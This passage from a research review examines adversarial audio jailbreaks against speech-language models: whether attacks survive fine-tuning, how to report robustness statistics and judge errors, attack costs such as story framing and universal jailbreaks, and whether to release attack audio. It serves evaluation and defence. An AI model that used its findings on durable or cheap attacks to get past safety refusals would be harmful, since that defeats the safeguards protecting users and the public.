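All the requests in this study were plain speech, with no adversarial perturbation. The results show that refusals can weaken, but they don't show that an old attack works again or that a new one becomes easier. A model's response to plain requests is a poor predictor of its response to attacks, as Huang and colleagues found with standard reasoning training.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, came closer to the missing test, using a text model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and ran three gradient-based text attacks on each version. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model and 20.0% to 21.7% of the time after tuning on general instructions or on engineering, legal or cybersecurity data. The individual rates appear to be multiples of 1.25%, which would mean 80 requests per test,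 so most of these increases would amount to one to four requests. Tuning on harmful data raised average success much more, to 42.5% with one dataset and 61.7% with another.

Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore made little difference to the attacks on this model. However, the team stopped training as soon as the loss reached a set level, and did not choose harmless examples for their similarity to harmful ones. They also did not report testing attacks made on the original model against the fine-tuned one.

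### Does adversarial training last?

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a speech-language model, tuned it for another task and attacked it again. The closest evidence comes from speech classifiers. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) trained three speech encoders to resist perturbations before choosing any task for them. They then froze the encoders and trained small classifiers on top using only clean audio.

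Their reasoning also explains why freezing the encoder helps. Let $z(x)$ be the representation that the classifier receives for a recording $x$, and $m(x)$ the distance from that representation to the nearest point where the classifier would change its answer. A perturbation $\delta$ cannot change a correct answer if

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2<m(x).$$

A new classifier changes the right-hand side, while the left-hand side depends only on the encoder and how the new task averages the encoder's layers. An average can't move farther than the layer that moves most, so limiting the movement of every layer also limits the movement of any average a later task might use. Mousavi and colleagues therefore ran PGD against all the layers, with extra weight on those that moved most, and penalised any change to the representation of clean speech.

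The researchers tested the classifiers with four new white-box attacks, two of them designed for this defence, with the adversarial noise 30 dB below the speech. An answer counted as robust only if it stayed correct under all four. With the Wav2Vec2 encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 5.5% to 62.2% for keyword spotting and from 0.8% to 26.5% for emotion recognition. Across three encoders and four tasks, accuracy under attack rose by an average of 46.4 percentage points, while accuracy on clean audio fell by 2.1 points. The gains were about 22 points smaller when only the last layer was protected, so a defence can lose much of its value if it ignores the layers a later task will use.

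Adversarial training repeated for each task still did better. On Wav2Vec2, it reached 63.0% average accuracy under attack, compared with 50.4% for the reusable encoder after a further adjustment to the classifiers. But it took 10.7 hours on a GPU for every task, while the reusable encoder took 18.9 hours once and about 20 minutes per task after that.

None of these tests changed the encoder after its adversarial training. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested such changes on image classifiers in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, retraining robust models on clean images a few layers at a time. Robustness held when they retrained only the last layers, but dropped suddenly as they included earlier ones. Retraining the whole network could remove its robustness, though methods designed to preserve earlier learning prevented much of the loss.

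Further tuning may weaken a robust encoder even when the training data is adversarial. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that updating a robust image encoder during adversarial instruction tuning lowered an image-language model's captioning score under a strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Freezing the encoder and tuning only the later parts worked better.

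A speech-language model may be harder to protect this way than a small classifier. Its language model can amplify a slight shift in the encoder's output, and also affects whether the system still refuses after a response starts badly. Later fine-tuning usually changes the language model, so refusals could disappear even if the encoder stays robust.

### A three-stage test

*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for text models, criticises the common practice of evaluating safety only on the original aligned model. A better experiment for adversarial audio would test one speech-language model before safety tuning, after it, and after later tuning on an ordinary task. At each stage, researchers would play the same harmful requests without a perturbation, replay the attack clips made on the first version, and compute a new attack.

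The unperturbed requests are essential for interpreting the replays. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Harmful answers per 100 requests (invented) | Before safety tuning | After safety tuning | After task tuning, case A | After task tuning, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 10 | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| Stored clips | 90 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Fresh attack | 90 | 85 | 90 | 86 |

With the stored clips, the model gives 40 harmful answers in both cases. In case A, its refusals have eroded: it already answers 30 of the requests without the clips, so they add only 10, about as many as before task tuning. In case B, the clips add 36, so the old attack has regained much of its effect. Testing only the fresh attack would miss this difference, because its results barely change in either case.

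Case B could happen even if task tuning doesn't change the perturbation's effect. In the earlier refusal-margin example, the old perturbation lowers the margin by 3, which is too little to make the model comply once safety tuning has raised the clean margin to 6. If task tuning brings the clean margin back down to 2, the model still refuses the plain request at odds of about 7 to 1, but the old perturbation lowers the margin to −1 and the model will probably comply. A developer who checked only plain requests could miss that the old recording works again.

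Researchers should save several versions of a model during task tuning, as Nafez and colleagues did with speech recognisers, because the final one may not be typical. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) repeatedly attacked image models during fine-tuning. On one dataset, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

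The experiment also needs a model with adversarial training in place of ordinary safety tuning, and task tuning with the encoder both frozen and trainable. A smaller experiment could start from the models in the benign fine-tuning study, which were already safety-tuned before that study. Researchers could compute attack clips on the original Qwen2.5-Omni, keep both the successful clips and some that fail, and play them all to the fine-tuned version. That would leave out the first stage, but it would show whether harmless tuning makes more of the old clips succeed.

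## How should robustness to adversarial audio be reported?

A robustness figure needs the number of clips it is based on, the accuracy of the judge that labelled the answers, and enough detail about the attack to show which kind of test was used. Without these, a reader can't tell a large improvement from a small one. Alexos and colleagues ran new attacks on their models after training, and their main result shows how much a percentage can change when someone examines how it was produced.

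### What 66 clips can show

Under the strongest attack tested, the larger model gave safe answers to 47 of the 66 test clips (71.2%) after adversarial training and 32 (48.5%) after safety fine-tuning.

A different set of 66 requests would have given somewhat different counts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ clips, it runs between

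$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $n=66$, it gives 59% to 81% after adversarial training and 37% to 60% after safety fine-tuning. The two intervals just overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the models differ. For that, the difference needs its own interval:

$$0.227\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.712\times0.288}{66}+\frac{0.485\times0.515}{66}}=0.227\pm0.163 .$$

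The advantage of adversarial training is therefore about 23 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 39. It is probably real but could be small or very large.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models heard the same clips. If adversarial training kept every safe answer that safety fine-tuning gave and added 15 more, the interval would shrink to about 13 to 33 points. If the two models' safe answers overlapped as little as the totals allow, it would widen to about 2 to 44. A one-page table of results for each clip would let readers calculate the correct interval.

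These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, because the paper reports one model per condition. They would also be too narrow if several clips contained the same question in different voices.

Reporting counts can also help readers spot missing data. One plotted safety rate in the paper is 81.2%, which is impossible with 66 clips but would fit 52 out of 64. Another, 41.5%, would fit 27 out of 65. A few answers may have been left out of the scoring. That wouldn't change the conclusions much, but readers shouldn't have to infer it from the percentages.

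### Correcting for the judge

The judge model caught 65% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe. Let $t$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $r$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share it reports as unsafe is

$$u=rt+f(1-t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{u-f}{r-f}.$$

The judge flagged 19 answers as unsafe after adversarial training and 34 after safety fine-tuning. If it caught 65% of the unsafe answers in each group and raised no false alarms, the true numbers would be about $19/0.65=29$ and $34/0.65=52$. The safety rates would then fall to 56% and 21%.

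| Assumption about the judge | Safety fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 48.5% | 71.2% | 22.7 points |
| Catches 65% of unsafe answers from both | 20.7% | 55.7% | 35.0 points |
| The same, and flags 10% of safe answers | 24.5% | 65.8% | 41.3 points |
| Catches 80% from the first and 50% from the second | 35.6% | 42.4% | 6.8 points |

Only the 65% comes from the paper. The other error rates are hypothetical and show how much the comparison depends on them. Alexos and colleagues argue that comparisons between the models are fair because the same judge scored them all. The second and third rows support this argument, since equal errors make both models look safer than they are but make the difference between them look smaller. The last row shows that if the judge misses more harmful answers after adversarial training, most of the apparent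 advantage could come from the judge's errors.

The 65% is also uncertain, because it comes from 100 answers and the paper doesn't say how many of those were unsafe. If 40 were, the judge caught 26 of them, and the interval for its true catch rate would run from about 50% to 78%. Rates below 52% are impossible under the simple correction, because they would mean the safety-tuned model gave more than 66 unsafe answers to 66 clips.

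With this much uncertainty, it makes sense to report the judge's raw figures first, with the corrected ones beside them. Readers can correct the figures under other assumptions if they know how many answers people labelled safe and unsafe for each model, and how many of each the judge got right.

### Agreement is a poor summary of a judge

Many papers give a single figure for how often the judge agreed with people. For instance, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.33% agreement. A judge with that agreement rate might wrongly flag harmless answers as often as it misses harmful ones, or it might rarely flag harmless answers but miss many harmful ones.

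Missed jailbreaks are common enough to worry about. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chat models with text and image jailbreaks and checked its automatic judge on 600 answers. The judge agreed with people 89.0% of the time and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe answers, but it missed 23.6% of all real jailbreaks and a third of the ones about biological threats.

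Human labellers also make mistakes. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the answers in that study, and their agreement was high even after allowing for chance. When reviewers rechecked, blind, the 84 answers on which the judge and the human had disagreed, they reversed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the judge's measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The review was worth doing, but it could only improve the judge's measured performance, because it didn't cover answers on which the judge and the first human agreed but might both have been wrong. In the audio study by Alexos and colleagues, four people each labelled a different set of 25 answers, so there is no way to tell how often they would have disagreed.

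A judge is hardest to check on the models that look safest. After the review, the sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks, so it couldn't be used to estimate how many of their jailbreaks the judge would miss. One remedy is to mix known harmful answers, written in the style of the model under test, into the answers the judge grades.

### What counts as a safe answer?

Even if a judge classifies every answer correctly, the reported safety rate depends on which answers count as safe. Aloufi and colleagues sorted answers to harmful spoken requests into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers, and counted the last two as unsafe. Without any attack, Phi-4-Multimodal refused about 50% of the requests and gave harmless answers to another 40%, so a developer could truthfully report that it refused about half of the requests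 or that it handled about 90% safely.

They also scored only requests that the model had understood, so that a misheard question would not count as a safe answer, as happened with SpeechGPT in earlier tests. However, if a defence makes speech harder to understand, the requests it garbles are excluded, and the safety rates before and after the defence cover different sets of requests. Reporting the share of requests understood alongside the safety rate addresses this problem.

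The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared spoken jailbreaks with versions altered by combinations of ordinary audio effects. One measure of success counted any answer that contained no standard refusal phrase, and the other used a judge model to decide whether the answer broke a safety policy.

| Model | No refusal phrase: original | Altered | Policy violation: original | Altered |
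|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

On the first measure the effects made all five models less safe, and on the second they made all five safer. The answers to altered audio were also less relevant, so the models may simply have understood less. The search that chose the effects had been looking for answers unlike a refusal, and it found them. Song and colleagues conclude that the altered audio weakens safety on most measures, but a reader who cares about harmful content could reasonably conclude the opposite. (The paper gives a different refusal-based baseline for GPT-4o elsewhere, 19.0% instead of 23.5%, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

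Some evaluations don't report how often the model gives harmful answers. Aloufi and colleagues computed perturbations on a surrogate speech recogniser and played them to Qwen2-Audio. The answers became shorter and slower but kept a similar meaning, and they describe the model as resilient. Their main comparison of clean and perturbed audio covers response time, length, meaning and tone, but not the share of harmful answers, so it is weak evidence about whether refusals held. An attacker with access to Qwen2-Audio's own weights could also compute more effective perturbations.

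### Curves instead of a single setting

Alexos and colleagues did better than most by testing several attack strengths. Each column below is for a fresh white-box attack on the larger model, with step size increasing from left to right.

| Safety rate | No attack | Weakest | | | | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | 97.0% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 60.6% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 100.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
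| Difference (points) | 3.0 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 22.7 |

A paper that reported only one column could give an advantage of 13 or 23 points, depending on the column. It could also describe the last column as 47% more safe answers or 44% fewer harmful ones. All of these figures are correct but give different impressions, so the curve and the counts are more useful than any single figure.

Plotting attack success against the signal-to-perturbation ratio, rather than step size, would show whether a defence stops attacks or only forces them to be louder. Larger steps usually make a louder perturbation, but step size is only a setting of the attack, and a listener or detector would notice the loudness. A second curve, of success against the number of steps, would show whether success had levelled off or was still rising when the attack stopped.

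### A model table

The next table lists what a report on a tuned or defended model should contain and the mistake each item prevents. The figures are for the larger model in Alexos et al., with 95% intervals in brackets. Counts are the number of answers the judge labelled harmful.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents | Safety fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and trained parts | Crediting a part that never changed | LoRA, placement not given | LoRA, placement not given |
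| No attack | Blaming the attack for answers the model gives anyway | 2 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Random noise | Mistaking an unstable model for a successful attack | not tested | not tested |
| Old audio, replayed | Assuming that recordings in circulation have stopped working | not tested | not tested |
| Fresh attack | Mistaking broken recordings for a robust model | 34 of 66 (40–63%) | 19 of 66 (19–41%) |
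| Attack designed around the defence | Taking the attacker's ignorance for the model's strength | not tested | not tested |
| Loudness of successful attacks | Missing a defence that only makes attacks louder | above 50 dB, not split by version | above 50 dB, not split by version |
| Harmless refusals and transcription errors | Rewarding a model that refuses or mishears everything | not tested | not tested |
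| Judge's accuracy | Treating missed harmful answers as safe | 65% caught, not split by version | 65% caught, not split by version |
| Playback | Assuming a file works through a loudspeaker | digital only | digital only |
| Retest after an update | Applying the result to a version nobody attacked | not tested | not tested |

Some of these gaps would take little work to fill. The team had already attacked the base model, so replaying those recordings to the other two versions would have taken 66 clips and no new optimisation. Papers should report replayed and fresh results side by side, because the two differed widely for the same defended recogniser in the TransferBreaker study.

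For a run-time defence, the table should include results with the defence on and off, and show whether the attacker computed the audio with the defence running. Attacks played through a loudspeaker need their own row, because audio that fails over a loudspeaker may still work when uploaded as a file.

### Measuring cost

A success rate does not distinguish an attack that takes a second from one that takes a week. Researchers could instead report the resources a successful attack requires, but that figure depends on which resources they count.

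The average number of steps in a successful attack is a common choice, and by that measure adversarial training hardly helped the larger model, with 19 steps against 17 after safety fine-tuning. But an attacker also pays for the failures. Suppose the attacker gives up on a clip after 50 steps, the limit in this test. The average cost of one harmful answer is then

$$\frac{34\times17+32\times50}{34}\approx64\ \text{steps}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{19\times19+47\times50}{19}\approx143\ \text{steps}.$$

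Adversarial training more than doubled the cost, though 143 steps on a short clip is still not much work.

In their comparison of ten models, Feng and colleagues measured time instead. Dividing the time per request by the success rate gives a rough estimate of the time needed to get each harmful answer. The last column is based on the assumption that a written warning in the prompt doesn't change the time per request.

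| Attack (no computed perturbation) | Seconds per request | Seconds per harmful answer, no defence | With a warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.3 | 47 | 1,110 |
| Request framed as a story | 11.9 | 32 | 123 |
| Up to 20 voices | 74.8 | 163 | 764 |
| Up to 20 sets of audio effects | 58.5 | 262 | 2,659 |

Trying many voices had the highest success rate, but the story took about a fifth as much time per harmful answer. Asking plainly also took less time per harmful answer than the two searches. The searches can still be useful to an attacker who wants one particular answer, because getting a different answer doesn't make up for a refusal. Some of the times are also uncertain. The 1,110-second figure, for example, is based on about three harmful answers in a thousand.

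Reports should list the time spent preparing an attack separately from the time spent using it. Of the 74.8 seconds for the voices, 43.5 went into making the audio, which an attacker can do in advance. An attacker who replays a stored file skips that step, which saves far more time if the file contains a perturbation that took hours to compute. Old recordings that still work are a concern mainly because they take little further effort to use.

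A defence's effect on response time should be reported just as carefully. For requests that all ten models refused, the VoiceShield filter cut the average response time from 2.8 seconds to 2.0, because a blocked request never reaches the model. The warning prompt also appeared to make answers faster, partly because they were shorter. The warning prompt's figure for requests that every model answered is based on only two requests, because at least one model refused each of the others.

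Timm and colleagues report how many dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Their leaderboard, with results as of mid-July 2026, covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

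Their more detailed estimate imagines an attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, keeps it if at least half succeed, and then tests the survivors on 103 requests in all:

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times d .$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test, $|V|$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The factor $d$ raises the cost when the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea, because an attacker who misses that idea finds nothing.

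The estimates depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Without the quick first test, the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $307 to about $3,300 for chemical weapons and from $581 to about $6,200 for cyberattacks. The ranking of the models stayed the same in every variation the team tried, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

The tester's skill affects the results as much as the method does. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 chosen at random. The price excludes the tester's wages. The study also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it describes as particularly effective against the most robust models.

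For the two models with no successful jailbreak, Timm and colleagues report a lower bound of about $14,200 in each area. The bound relies on the rule that if $n$ independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. It applies only to their pool of candidates, not to better attacks. The same rule is useful for audio. With no attack, the adversarially trained model gave no harmful answers to 66 clips, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%, even before allowing for errors by the judge.

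A dollar figure for adversarial audio would need to account for at least the computing cost of making the perturbation, the number of queries to the target, the number of requests for which one perturbation works, and whether the attacker already has a suitable surrogate model. The result would not be comparable with the leaderboard's prices, which come from chat messages and include no computed audio.

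### Should researchers release attack audio?

Replaying old attacks on a fine-tuned model requires the original recordings, so it is hard to study which attacks survive fine-tuning if every team keeps its files private. If teams released their audio, anyone could check an old result, and a developer could run the same files on each new version of a model. The files would have to keep their exact samples, because lossy compression might remove a faint perturbation and make a model look safer than it is.

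Researchers have mostly been cautious about what they release. The SpeechGuard team withheld its models and training data. Feng and colleagues don't release optimised audio or tools that automate their attacks. Song and colleagues share their collection of 1,495 spoken jailbreaks and the altered versions with applicants who fill in a form and accept a non-commercial licence. The team can withdraw access after a credible report of misuse, but that doesn't delete copies already downloaded.

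The case against release is strongest for adversarial recordings that still work after fine-tuning. Researchers want to study these recordings, but they would also work against private models made from the same public one. Developers can update a hosted service, but they can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. A recording that works only on one old version is safe to share but not very informative.

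However, anyone who can run a white-box attack on an open model can make new audio without help, so release mainly helps people who lack that skill. The risk therefore depends on the file. A perturbation for a single recorded request reveals at most one answer, which may be easy to find elsewhere. A universal perturbation can be added to requests its maker never considered, so it deserves much tighter control.

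Public attack files also become less useful as a test. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact versions that circulate widely. If a developer trains on a public set of attack audio, good results on that set may show only that the model has learned to recognise those files.

Researchers could reasonably publish their clip-by-clip results and release recordings with harmless targets, such as making the model say a fixed phrase. Others could use these to study durability, though attacks with harmless targets may be more or less durable than jailbreaks. A trusted institute could hold the harmful recordings, play them to a developer's new model and publish only the counts. Timm and colleagues already do something similar with their report. They gave the developers an unredacted copy before publication and offer it on request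 to governments, safety institutes and established researchers.

### Reports from developers

Only the developer of a closed model can fill in some rows of the model table. Outside testers can replay audio and measure refusals, but they can't compute a white-box attack without the weights. They also have to test the model together with any filters in the service, so they can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

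These results belong in the system card, where a developer describes a model's tests and limits at release. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Timm and colleagues survey what developers report about computed perturbations in the 2026 cards for speech-capable models, so this remains unchecked. A low jailbreak rate in a card shouldn't count as evidence of robustness to adversarial audio unless the developer names the attack, states whether the tester used the weights, and reports a result for audio input separately from text.

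Test dates matter more for hosted services than for open models, because a service can change without any visible sign. Timm and colleagues record the week in which they tested each model and the reasoning setting they used. Their retest of Grok shows why one overall figure isn't enough. Expert-guided testing found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so a developer who had just fixed that weakness and retested nothing else would have reported an improvement. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.
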